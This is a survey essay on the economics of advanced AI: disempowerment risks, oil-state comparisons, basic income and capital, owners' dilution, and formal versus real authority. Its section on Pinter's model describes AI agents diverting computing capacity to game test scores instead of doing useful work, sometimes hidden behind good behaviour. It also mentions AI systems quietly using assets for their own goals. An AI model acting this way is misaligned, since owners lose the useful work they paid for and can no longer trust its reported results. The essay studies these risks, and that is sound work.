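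Drago and Laine named the problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its income from natural resources has less reason to educate its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to prepare for life without it, and they still need people as soldiers and officials. AI could keep improving and could also replace the soldiers and officials.

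*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), drawing on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered them personally and stopped production. AI and robots would keep production going during such unrest, surveillance could catch rebels early, and a country's military strength would no longer depend on its population. Elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income. Tax revenue would also fall just when more people needed help, because governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Carvalho presents this scenario as a low-probability catastrophe.

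Being needed has never been enough by itself to protect people. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no rights. Usefulness protects people when they can withhold their work or join with others to make demands. This supports the pessimists, since full automation would leave people no labour to withhold, but it also suggests that being able to withhold something else of value could protect them instead.

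Property is no safer than transfers in this respect, because it also depends on force. A deed protects a house only as long as somebody would remove an intruder. If machines did the policing, owners would depend on whoever the machines obeyed or, if they obeyed nobody, on the machines themselves. AI systems might also respect one another's property for Assadi's reasons but not respect people's, just as people don't extend property rights to pigs. When Filan raised the treatment of animals, Assadi answered that animals have never taken part in a system of mutual restraint, whereas people and AI systems could already share a property system by the time AI systems became much stronger. This makes the early years important, but it doesn't explain why the strongest members would keep the old rules if they could write new ones that suited them better.

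### Replies to the pessimists

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Kulveit paper, replies that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, humanity as a whole would lose power only if AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims nobody intended. Otherwise power would end up with a few owners, executives and officials. The leaders of a handful of countries and companies could see the danger coming, ask honest AI advisers about it and agree to stop.

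This is a good reply to the claim that everybody would lose power, but it doesn't help a person who owns no shares and holds no office. The notes acknowledge this and treat concentration of power as a serious risk. They also suggest that people can wait and deal with a gradual problem as it appears. Waiting is reasonable only if people keep enough influence to act later, and Carvalho wants reforms now because he thinks special interests will become entrenched. The vote of a tenant with no savings might matter in 2027 but count for very little by the time the danger is obvious to everyone.

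Goldstein and Salib, who also proposed trade with AI systems, give a fuller reply in *Liberalism Forever*. They write that voters do not want to starve, and that if most people lost their jobs, calls for redistribution would come from the majority instead of a small, poor minority. Redistribution would also keep people in control of consumer demand, because firms would still have to make what people with money wanted to buy.

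They also think the comparison with oil states is wrong. The economist Hazem Beblawi described the "rentier state" as one that lives mainly on income from outside the domestic economy, which only a small share of its people are needed to collect. In the typical case, the state owns the oil. A state that taxed private AI companies would still depend on the citizens who owned them, because those owners could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike now.

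Only owners could make this threat, so the number of people the state would have to listen to depends on how widely AI systems are owned. If three companies owned them, the state would have to listen only to those companies' shareholders. Goldstein and Salib answer this concern with selectorate theory, which holds that leaders keep power by satisfying the smallest group whose support they need. In a democracy that group is just over half of the voters, so a leader could win easily by taxing or seizing one rich company and sharing the proceeds. This argument depends on votes still deciding who governs, which Drago, Laine and Carvalho doubt. It also protects transfers by making property insecure, so it offers little reassurance to people who plan to live off their shares.

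Goldstein and Salib's best argument draws on a model by Acemoglu and Robinson, in which poor people who threaten to revolt don't trust the rich to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise believable, because voters then set taxes and the vote is hard to take away. Transfers can therefore outlast the threat of revolt that produced them. However, an elite that no longer feared revolt would also have less to fear from ending elections. Goldstein and Salib respond that new weapons may become so cheap that citizens are more dangerous to governments than before. This is possible, but it would be unpleasant for people's income to depend on their ability to threaten the government.

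### Oil states

Oil and mineral states are the closest thing to a test, since their governments get much of their money without needing most citizens to work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from, and would see a shift toward the pattern of resource states as a sign of the intelligence curse. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

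Their own numbers cast doubt on that test. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, but the World Bank estimates that nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, whereas the Congo has suffered wars and authoritarian rule. The quality of government before the money arrived seems to matter at least as much as the amount. This supports Goldstein and Salib's argument that Norway's government still needs democratic consent and private companies to extract the oil. But Norway also raises most of its revenue from other sources and needs its workers, so it does not show how a democracy behaves when its people's only leverage is their votes.

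Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a cleaner comparison because neither was a democracy. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on the two countries. Both were desperately poor when their long-serving rulers took over in the 1970s, and both later had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person per year.

| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
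|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Oman's rulers spent heavily on public services without needing taxes from the population, so an incentive to neglect people does not always lead to neglect. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in such states decide how much to share according to the threats they see to their survival. If they are right, Oman is less reassuring, because a ruler with a loyal robot army would see fewer threats. The comparison also covers only two countries, and one unusually good or bad ruler could explain much of the difference.

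### Groups that lost their power

Some groups in the past have lost their power or usefulness and had to rely on their rights. Assadi told AXRP that conquerors rarely take everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico, and the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands and titles throughout British rule in India, losing them only in 1948. But these families were still useful. Assadi explains that the Spanish found Mexico easier to run through rulers whom people already obeyed.

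The Cherokees are a harder case for his view. In his account, President Jefferson hoped Native Americans would take up modern farming, keep the smaller amount of land they would then need, and give up the rest in partly forced sales. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a system of government modelled on the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Jackson abandoned the deals. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokees and against Georgia, but by 1839 the federal government had driven most of them west.

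Assadi thinks that this was irrational as well as unjust, because it taught tribes further west not to trust the United States. He may be right about that. But the settlers who took the land did not pay for the lost trust, and the United States kept expanding. People who want property can take it even when theft is bad for the country as a whole, so an argument that expropriation is irrational doesn't show that it won't happen. The Cherokees had done much of what Assadi recommends to people who want to be safe, by joining a shared system early. (He treats the near-destruction of Aboriginal Tasmanians by British colonization as different, because the Tasmanians had never been part of the settlers' property system and the technological gap was far wider.)

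Japan's samurai were more like people who live on transfers, because their families received hereditary stipends as a warrior class. As Carvalho notes, conscripted peasants with modern rifles made the samurai's skill with swords worthless after the Meiji restoration of 1868. The new government taxed the stipends and then, in 1876, forced the samurai to exchange them for government bonds, which inflation soon eroded. The samurai got a poor settlement rather than losing everything at once, and many of them became officials, teachers or policemen, which nobody could do under full automation.

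### How much control to give people

If people's claims are only as good as their ability to defend them, the form of their income matters as well as the amount. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give individuals, assuming that the state raises the same share of national income in each case. The table shows their ranking and who could end each arrangement.

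| Arrangement | What a citizen has | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from rich owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash, and a vote for the government that pays it | The government, or firms that escape its taxes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for a government that holds shares and may pay out the dividends | The government |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Income-earning assets, such as shares with votes | A government that seizes them, or citizens who sell |
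| UBC with switches | The same, plus a device that can stop particular machines | Anyone who can disable the device |

Philanthropy could last if the rich cooperated only with those who gave, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that. UBI would reach everybody, and it is more secure than philanthropy because voters choose the government, which can tax and regulate firms. However, a citizen's only protection would be that vote. Some versions would ban people from borrowing against future payments, so nobody could spend a lifetime's income in a year.

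A sovereign wealth fund would give the state an owner's powers as well as a lawmaker's, so it could vote at shareholder meetings and collect dividends wherever a company moved. That partly answers Carvalho's worry that AI companies could move their taxable profits to low-tax countries. The benefits can take different forms, since Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents while Norway's supports public services.

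Under UBC, citizens would receive dividends directly and vote their own shares, so a new government could not redirect the money without taking property from millions of people. But UBC does not always give citizens more influence over companies than a democratic fund would. Ten million people with one share each would struggle to agree, while a fund holding the same ten million shares could outvote management. Trammell and Ho therefore say only that funds and UBC both give more control than UBI, not that UBC is better in every respect.

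Under their most extreme option, some valuable equipment would also have a device that let its owner redirect, stop or even destroy it. They admit that such "kill switches" may sound cartoonish, and that a careless version would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. The example is meant as a comparison with strikes. Workers can stop working without asking permission, and enough of them together can stop a factory. When robots run the factory, people have no similar way to stop it. With switches, the owners of a fifth of the robots could respond to a cancelled election by halting a fifth of production, or more if other machines depended on theirs.

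The comparison with strikes has limits. An employer has to find and train people to replace strikers, but an automated economy could build more robots without switches. Suppose a fifth of all robots had switches. If the number of robots doubled every year and none of the new ones had a switch, that share would fall to a tenth after one year and about 0.02% after ten. The law would have to require switches on new machines too, while the people who wanted to avoid them were getting richer. The power to stop machines could also belong to the wrong people. Carvalho fears that AI companies could cut off entire countries from the systems that did their work.

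People with a generous UBI could buy some of this control themselves by spending part of it on bonds, on shares with or without votes, or on a family farm. They could also buy nothing and rely on future payments. Trammell and Ho compare this with the old argument over whether to give poor people money or food stamps, and offer three reasons why a state might give capital instead of cash.

People may save too little or invest badly, especially if they grew up in a world where they could always earn a wage and trust the state. If the state gives them shares, they may sell them for too little. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people sold them cheaply. Ownership then became concentrated in a few hands. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also stop people from using their wealth in an emergency.

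Widespread ownership may also protect people other than the owners. If a few people controlled most of the capital, including self-replicating drones, they could dominate everyone else. Each person who buys a voting share makes this slightly less likely for the whole country but pays the full price. Even careful, well-informed people would therefore buy less control than would be good for the group, so a state could make them all better off by giving out voting shares. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that gun owners protect their neighbours as well as themselves from an oppressive government.

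Finally, the state may be able to do the job more efficiently. Some of the best investments are open only to large investors, so one big fund could earn more for small savers than they could earn separately. The state could also probably get switches fitted faster than millions of small shareholders each asking a company to modify its machines. But this would put the state in charge of a safeguard partly meant to restrain it, and owners would need some way to test that their switches worked.

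## How owners can lose their share or their say

Even with perfect protection against theft, owners' share of total wealth could shrink because wealth they did not own grew faster. Owners could also keep legal ownership of all their assets but gradually stop deciding what those assets were used for.

The usual precedent is the European landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital, dominated politics and lived on rent, much as people would live on income from machines in the central scenario. British landowners did not lose their land to a revolution, but within about 150 years they no longer led the economy. The argument that human owners would also lose their position has five parts: capital changes form, nobody can invest in the whole of a changing economy, newcomers keep some of the value they create, growth makes old fortunes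 a smaller share of total wealth, and managers know more than owners.

### When capital changes form

For most of history, productive capital was mainly farmland. Factories, canals and railways later earned more than land, and people could keep building them, so an industrialist who started with a small loan could become richer than a duke. AI could again change which capital matters, so someone who owned a share of every asset in 2026 might own very little of what mattered in 2060.

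The British figures fit this story at first sight. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, report that 189 people died between 1809 and 1858 leaving more than a million pounds, and 95% of them were landowners. Of the 273 who did so between 1900 and 1939, 7% were. Landowners' share fell partly because there were more millionaires of other kinds, but the number of landed millionaires also fell, from about 180 to about 19.

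But land itself did well for most of this time. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, and after falling by 27% they were still more than twice their 1790 level in 1910. The landowners' bigger problem was that they hardly invested in anything else. Only 2.3% of the founders of large industrial firms between 1750 and 1850 came from the peerage and gentry, and landowners bought few government bonds or East India Company shares. Many borrowed against their estates to pay for their way of life, and in 1847 one observer claimed that between half and two thirds of English land was mortgaged. A legal device called entail also stopped many of them from splitting or selling their estates.

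Doepke and Zilibotti doubt that a lack of skill kept landowners out of industry. Farmers with no industrial experience made up 22% of industrialists' fathers, and mines, canals and railways needed land, which should have favoured the people who owned it. Younger sons, who had no estate to run, did not go into business in larger numbers. Doepke and Zilibotti think parents teach their children tastes that suit the lives they expect them to lead. Craftsmen, who had to train for years before they earned much, taught patience and hard work, while landowners taught their children to enjoy leisure.

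If this is right, the precedent is less threatening in that people who own machines could save and diversify, which the landowners did not do. It is more worrying in that a society living on dividends would give every family the landowners' reasons to neglect saving. Industrialists' heirs declined too. In a study of 1,149 British business leaders that Doepke and Zilibotti cite, third-generation owners clearly did worse than founders. If machines saved more patiently than people, as Korinek suggested in 2018 that they might, they would be in the craftsmen's position.

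The aristocracy also did better than the millionaire counts suggest. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) studied what hereditary peers left when they died. They found that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, that the decline had no link to farmland prices, and that it followed the decline in the wealth of rich people in general. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average peer's wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. That keeps peers in the richest 1%, even though the records omit wealth held in trusts.

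These findings are compatible because one concerns who the richest people were and the other concerns what happened to titled families. New peerages also went to rich businessmen, which raises the average. A class can stop running an economy while most of its members stay comfortable.

Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2019) found in *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* that Swedish nobles, under 0.5% of the population, held 29% of private wealth in 1750 and 5% in 1900, a relative loss of about 1.2% a year. If nobles were still about 0.5% of the population in 1900, the average noble was about ten times as rich as the average Swede, down from 60 times in 1750. But a few super-rich nobles account for much of that average, and a large minority of nobles were no richer than other Swedes.

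### Investing in everything

An owner who cannot predict the next kind of capital could try to buy a little of everything. Index funds do this for companies listed on stock exchanges, but much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from companies that are private or don't exist yet.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) builds on work by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, who pointed out that the capital that displaces existing owners often belongs to future innovators. These people have not yet entered the economy, so they cannot sell shares today. Shares in listed AI companies are only a partial hedge, and the paper attributes part of their high price to demand for this protection. In its model, a cautious household that cannot insure itself may rationally want to block AI even when AI would benefit society as a whole. Redistribution funded by explosive growth could solve the problem.

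Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, calculate that stock prices and dividends grew two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy during the twentieth century, partly because new enterprises supplied some of the growth. Over a hundred years, that gap shrinks a shareholding to about a seventh of its original size relative to the economy.

That number exaggerates what careful owners would lose, because it leaves out the dividends they could reinvest. If shares pay 4% a year, an owner who spends half and reinvests half closes a two-point gap. *Economic growth and equity returns* (2005) explains that the missing growth goes to people who put their savings into new firms, instead of to existing shareholders. So dilution mostly hurts owners who spend their whole income, and people who live on dividends have to spend some of it.

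Owners can also lose their share if new businesses don't want their money. Early industrialists often didn't want landowners' money, because factories were fairly cheap and industrialists could expand out of profits. Building advanced AI currently takes enormous amounts of outside money, which gives today's investors a better chance to buy in than landowners had. That could change if an AI company became profitable enough to pay for its own growth.

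### How quickly leakage adds up

Newcomers can end up with wealth even if existing owners start with all the capital. Suppose someone owns three identical robots, and three renters could earn 105, 130 and 200 a year with one. An owner who knew these figures could charge each renter the full amount and collect 435. An owner who doesn't know them and has to charge everyone the same does best at 105, which brings in 315 and leaves the renters with 120, more than a quarter of the total. That 120 is value leakage, the part of new wealth that goes to newcomers instead of existing owners.

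Feudal landlords lost little by knowing less than their tenants, since harvests were fairly predictable and tenants had few alternatives. But when a landlord rented out a riverside site for a mill, only the mill owner knew what the site was worth to the mill. The gap in knowledge could be much wider under full automation. Owners can reduce the loss by taking a percentage of profits instead of a fixed rent, as venture capital funds do, but they can't take all the profit, because a newcomer who kept nothing would have no reason to take part.

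Small losses of share compound. If owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, their share halves after about 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, it halves after about 7. If each round is one doubling of the economy, 7 rounds take 140 years when the economy doubles every 20 years, but only 7 years when it doubles every year.

A shrinking share can still be a growing fortune. If total wealth doubles each round, owners who keep 90% hold 35% of it after ten rounds, but they are about 357 times richer than when they began. They become poorer in absolute terms only if the economy grows by less than about 11% a round. (How much a smaller share matters is a separate question, which comes later.)

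The stronger claim is that owners must capture 100% of new value or eventually lose almost everything. Whether it holds depends on what they fail to keep. The table compares three rules for an economy that doubles each round.

| | Owners lose 10% of all their wealth | Owners lose 10% of the gains on their own capital | Owners get 90% of everyone's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share after 1 round | 90% | 95% | 95% |
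| Share after 10 rounds | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Share after 50 rounds | 0.5% | 8% | 90% |
| Wealth after 10 rounds, compared with the start | 357 times | 613 times | 922 times |

Under the first two rules, newcomers keep all the gains on what they already have, so the owners' share tends to zero. Under the third, some of those gains flow back, and the share never falls below 90%. More generally, if owners lose a fraction l of the gains on their own capital and receive a fraction t of the gains on newcomers' capital, their share settles at

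t / (l + t),

however fast the economy grows. With l at 10% and t at 30%, they keep 75% for ever. So owners don't need to stop every leak, as long as they hold stakes in the newcomers or a government taxes the newcomers and passes on the proceeds. Both are much easier if people arrange them before the newcomers are powerful.

### Whether the newcomers would be people

When merchants overtook landowners, different people became rich, but humans still held all of the world's wealth. The same would be true if a 25-year-old founded a company that made every existing AI firm obsolete. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if wealth went to AI systems, and an AI system that is somebody's property can't keep any. The leakage argument is therefore about inequality unless AI systems can hold wealth, in law or in fact.

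AI systems could legally own property if legislators allowed it, as Assadi, Salib and Goldstein propose for the sake of peace. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a possible result, in which AI systems respect human property, both humans and AI systems accumulate capital, and the human share of the economy gradually shrinks towards zero without anyone taking anything from humans. Inequality among humans might stay fairly limited.

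Legislators could also refuse to leave autonomous AI systems without an owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that the law should assign such a system to its "parent", the party it came from, even if courts one day recognize entities that no human controls. Its reasons are economic. When nobody knows who owns something, people leave it idle, neglect it and can't borrow against it. The rule would also help preserve humanity's share, though that is not why the paper proposes it.

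It is harder to prevent AI systems from holding wealth in practice than from owning it legally. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes human-owned companies, called A-corps, that would hold assets for AI systems to work with. If an A-corp did well, its owner might rationally offer the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals, though the paper adds that owners would not naturally want to pay for goals that differed from their own. Still, every asset could have a human owner on paper while a growing share served AI systems' goals, and wealth statistics would not record the change.

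Loyal AI systems would remove much of the problem. A landowner with an entirely loyal steward as shrewd as any mill owner would have had little to fear from industry. If people's AI systems were as capable as any others and reliably worked for them, people who held 90% of the capital would also have about 90% of the talent. They could find new companies early, bargain well and notice when an agent kept something back. Much of the leakage argument therefore depends on whether owners can get their AI systems to do what they want.

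### Having the right to decide and deciding

Owners of large companies already have difficulty overseeing human managers. A shareholder with a stake in 500 firms has little reason to study any one of them, while each firm's managers work on it full time. Owners of AI companies are further removed from decisions, because an AI system's behavior depends on how engineers and executives train and instruct it, and ordinary shareholders have no direct part in that.

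The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave this gap its standard description in 1997. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual influence over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model, an owner learns enough to judge the possible projects with probability E, and a manager does so with probability e. An informed owner chooses. An uninformed owner accepts what the manager suggests, so the manager's choice prevails with probability

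(1 − E) × e.

If the owner of an automated company understood 5% of its decisions and the AI manager understood 99%, the AI would in practice decide about 94% of them.

How much the owner loses from this depends on how often the owner and manager agree. Suppose a project is worth 1 to the owner if they would have chosen it, and 0 otherwise. If the two favour the same project 90% of the time, the owner in this example still gets about 0.90 per decision. If they agree half the time, the owner gets 0.52. So an owner can lose nearly all real authority and hardly be worse off, as long as the manager wants the same things. The owner could study the company more closely, but that takes time, and Aghion and Tirole also argue that a closely watched manager has less reason to look for good projects.

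### What might restrain an AI manager

An AI manager that uses an owner's computers for something else gives up useful output. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models whether the value of that output would restrain the AI. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, draws on the distinction between formal and real authority. The owner keeps the right to the computers but cannot reverse what the AI has already done with them.

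Each firm has a fixed amount of AI computing capacity, A. An AI agent splits it between useful work, a, and an unauthorized task, b, so A = a + b. In Pinter's example, the firm makes software, and the unauthorized task is scoring well on tests without delivering working software. The owner then hires workers to complement the useful capacity. Finally, a disaster may strike all firms and destroy part of their output. This becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity, since one agent's unauthorized actions can damage other firms.

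The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the test score. Where it diverts anything, it chooses b so that

m × Π_a = ψ / (b₀ + b).

On the left side, Π_a is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and m is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep after a possible disaster. The right side is the extra reward from diverting one more unit, where ψ is the weight the agent gives to the score and b₀ controls how quickly the reward fades as b grows. The agent stops diverting when the two sides are equal.

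Prices push the agent back towards useful work. When agents divert more capacity, less remains for useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful capacity more profitable. With Pinter's illustrative numbers, halving useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit of it by 59% if wages stay the same, and by 74% once they have fallen.

The shared risk works in the opposite direction. More diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers m and therefore the expected profit from useful work, but doesn't reduce the value of the agent's test score. Diversion then becomes more attractive, which raises the risk again. This feedback depends on the assumption that disasters reduce profits more than scores, and it would disappear if both fell by the same proportion.

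If the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can end up in very different states. An equilibrium here is a level of diversion that agents would choose if they expected everyone else to choose it. One of Pinter's examples has three equilibria. The table gives his level of diversion for each and what his equations imply at that level, with output measured against an economy without diversion.

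| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Output people can expect to keep | Strength of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% | 0.58 |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 16% | 1.37 |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% | 0.38 |

The last column gives the further diversion that one extra unit of diversion would cause through the added risk, after prices adjust. At the middle level it is above 1, so small errors in agents' expectations would grow, and the economy would move towards one of the other two levels, which are both stable. In the bad one, people still own all the computers, but agents use 87% of them for something else.

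An agent can also have a bad objective without acting on it. In the same example, if ψ is below about 0.0167, agents divert nothing. Between 0.0167 and 0.020, both zero diversion and a high level of diversion are equilibria. Above about 0.027, only the high level is an equilibrium. An owner who saw a well-behaved agent in the middle range could not tell from its behaviour that the economy might switch to high diversion.

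These numbers are illustrative. To find plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms, three times each. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. This is weak evidence because the low diversion mostly reflects the AI models' assumptions, as Pinter acknowledges, and two of their more pessimistic scenarios imply disaster risks of 68% and 83%.

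Pinter's agents also earn a score from what they divert instead of accumulating it as wealth. If they could use diverted capacity to build more for themselves, even a small diversion would compound. An agent that kept and reinvested 2% of the stock each year would halve its owner's share in about 34 years.

Pinter models automation by reducing the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55% while keeping AI capacity fixed. Useful work becomes more profitable, so diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6%, but wages also fall by about 11%. If no tasks needed people, output in this one-product version would equal a constant times useful capacity. Useful work would be rewarding, but the price effect would disappear because the profit from another unit would no longer rise as useful capacity became scarce.

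### Too much AI or too little

Even if every owner understood the agent perfectly, the market could build the wrong amount of AI. In the model with one product, the market builds too much as long as the feedback is below 1. An owner who installs more computers takes into account some diversion by their own agent, but ignores two wider effects. When many firms expand together, they push up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and increases diversion everywhere. Expansion also adds to the risk other firms face, and this risk causes further diversion.

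In Pinter's example, firms install 1 unit of capacity. The last bit costs 0.200 and is worth that much to its owner, but only 0.141 to society. The best amount for society is about 0.86 units, so firms overbuild by about a sixth. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, they would not overbuild.

With two products the result can reverse. Suppose the economy makes software and devices that people use together, and only the software agents divert much of their capacity from useful work. More AI capacity in the device sector produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then put more of their capacity into useful work. Device makers don't take this benefit into account, so they invest too little.

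In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. An extra unit of capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units in the first sector but lowers it by 0.021 in the second. A small tax on capacity therefore makes people better off in the first sector and worse off in the second. A common tax on both helps, because the gain from the first outweighs the loss from the second. Expanding the second sector remained beneficial in 25 of the 27 variations Pinter tried.

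This exception depends on how easily customers can switch between the two goods. Expanding one sector makes agents in the other behave better only if the elasticity of substitution between the goods is below 1 + 1/ℓ, where ℓ is labour's weight in production. This limit is 3.5 when ℓ is 0.4 and 11 when ℓ is 0.1. Because the limit rises as ℓ falls, the prices of goods could still restrain agents in an economy that hardly needed workers.

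Owners can also pay to check on their agents, for instance with hidden tests that are harder to game. They don't always spend too little on this, because if every firm checks more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes some of the improvement. But in the one-product model, moving a little money from new capacity to checking helps, because it lowers diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

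One company might run the AI agents of many firms. In Pinter's extension for this case, a large controller has a reason to divert more, because diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, and a reason to divert less, because a disaster would hurt all its clients at once. Without workers, only the second reason would remain, so a single controller would divert less than many small agents. This result assumes the controller still gives weight to its clients' profits. If it stopped, the owners would have no rival provider to turn to.

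## How economic theory counts human gains and losses

Economists usually judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's preferences. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. By these standards, it does not matter in itself whether an economy needs workers. If machines produce more than people did and people get the output, losing their jobs harms them only to the extent that they wanted to work.

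This is a choice of values, and it explains why many economists find little to regret in full automation, provided the income reaches everybody. Hausman and McPherson (1998), in *Economics and ethics*, point out that people can also judge policies by liberty, justice and equality. Two theorems support the economists' view.

### The two welfare theorems

By the first welfare theorem, a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient if people can trade everything they care about, nobody can influence prices, and everyone always wants a little more of something.

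To see why, suppose another possible outcome would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new bundle of goods must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, because otherwise they could have afforded something slightly better. So the new bundles together cost more than the present ones. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at current prices, so they cannot supply the new bundles.

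This proof does not require that people work, or even that everyone survives. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) imagine a free market in which wages fall below the cost of staying alive. The median American family's wealth equals only about two years of income, so most families would soon run out. Letting them starve would still be Pareto efficient, since feeding them would leave the owners with less. They call this outcome "incredibly cruel".

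According to the second welfare theorem, under some further conditions, a government can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then leaving markets alone. It could therefore compensate displaced workers with shares or cash, without having to preserve their jobs.

The second theorem does not settle which outcome to choose. Americans at the 90th percentile consume about four times as much as those at the 10th. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that, under a common assumption about how quickly extra spending loses its value, a government would have to care 16 times as much about the richer person to consider this distribution ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* warns against reading values into such theorems, which help clarify ethical positions but do not oblige anyone to accept them.

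### When losing a job costs little

In the simplest version of Korinek and Juelfs's model, work means giving up free time for pay. A person's well-being is

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ),

where c is consumption, c₀ is what the person needs to survive, and ℓ is the fraction of time spent working. Suppose that someone needs 10 to survive, gets 30 from property and could earn 60 by working all the time. If u and v are both logarithms, this person works a third of the time, earns 20 and lives on 50. If a machine then takes the job, a property income of 36.7 would leave them exactly as well off as before. They have lost 20 in pay but need only 6.7 in compensation, because they have gained free time.

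Korinek and Juelfs then consider a planner who wants the greatest total well-being for a whole population. The planner would give everyone the same income and assign the most work to the most productive people. As machines improved, the planner would phase out work, starting with the least productive people, until eventually nobody worked. The least productive would be the best off, since they would have the same income as everyone else and more free time.

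Real markets would not produce this result. Korinek and Juelfs show that markets could if people had been able to insure themselves and their descendants against technological change before anyone knew who would gain from it. They suggest that the first humans would have had to buy this insurance. Since nobody sells it, the comforting conclusion about lost jobs depends on governments making payments that markets would not.

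Full automation would also strain other assumptions behind the theorems:

| Assumption | How full automation strains it |
|---|---|
| People can insure against every risk | Nobody sells insurance against all human labour losing its value |
| No seller can influence prices | An AI model costs a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, so its developer has to charge more than a copy costs |
| Only people consume | AI systems could use resources for purposes of their own |
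| Preferences are fixed | AI systems could change what people want |
| People choose for themselves | AI agents could choose for them, and choose differently |
| Buyers know what they are buying | AI could produce false evidence faster than anyone could check it |

Governments have long used social insurance, patents and competition law to deal with missing insurance markets and monopoly, but they have much less experience with economies in which it is unclear who the consumers are or whether their choices are their own.

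### AI systems as consumers

Korinek and Juelfs argue that something has to use what an economy produces, but it need not be a person. Machines could make goods that other machines need, and server farms could replace farms that grow food. Their argument responds to a common objection to the idea of mass impoverishment, which is that companies need customers who earn wages.

Korinek's 2018 model, which treats people and machines alike, shows how such an economy would work. Economists usually describe people's behaviour by preferences and machines' behaviour by technology, but Korinek observes that the two descriptions have the same form. In his model, both groups use resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. Total output is

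Y = F(A_h × L_h, A_m × L_m, T),

where L_h and L_m are the work of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and T is something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Everything produced goes to one group or the other:

X_h + X_m = Y.

Here X_h is what people absorb and X_m is what machines absorb. Machines that are productive enough can support a larger human population. If a tractor adds more food than the land used for its fuel crops would have grown, the same farm can feed more people. If it adds less, tractors and people compete for the land. The danger to people comes from T, because when land or energy is scarce, people cannot use what machines absorb. The equations allow L_h and X_h to be zero, so an economy could run with no people in it.

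In the model, growth also differs between consumers who buy different things. Suppose that total income in dollars doubles, food prices stay the same and computing becomes 90% cheaper. With a constant share of that income, a person who bought only food could buy twice as much as before, while a machine that bought only computing could buy twenty times as much. Official growth figures are meant to describe what people, firms and governments buy, and would not show who benefited from the growth.

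When Korinek presented the model, he estimated that the machine economy had already been growing by more than 10% a year for a decade while the human economy almost stagnated, according to the Darden School of Business. He counted technology firms such as Google and Facebook as artificial agents, but people own those firms and use their products, so the firms' growth is weak evidence that machines were taking resources from people.

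If they ever did, Korinek suggests, governments could guarantee everyone a subsistence income, steer research towards technologies that help people, or give people restricted property rights, which he calls a "human reservation". These might include rights to farmland that people could use but never sell to a machine.

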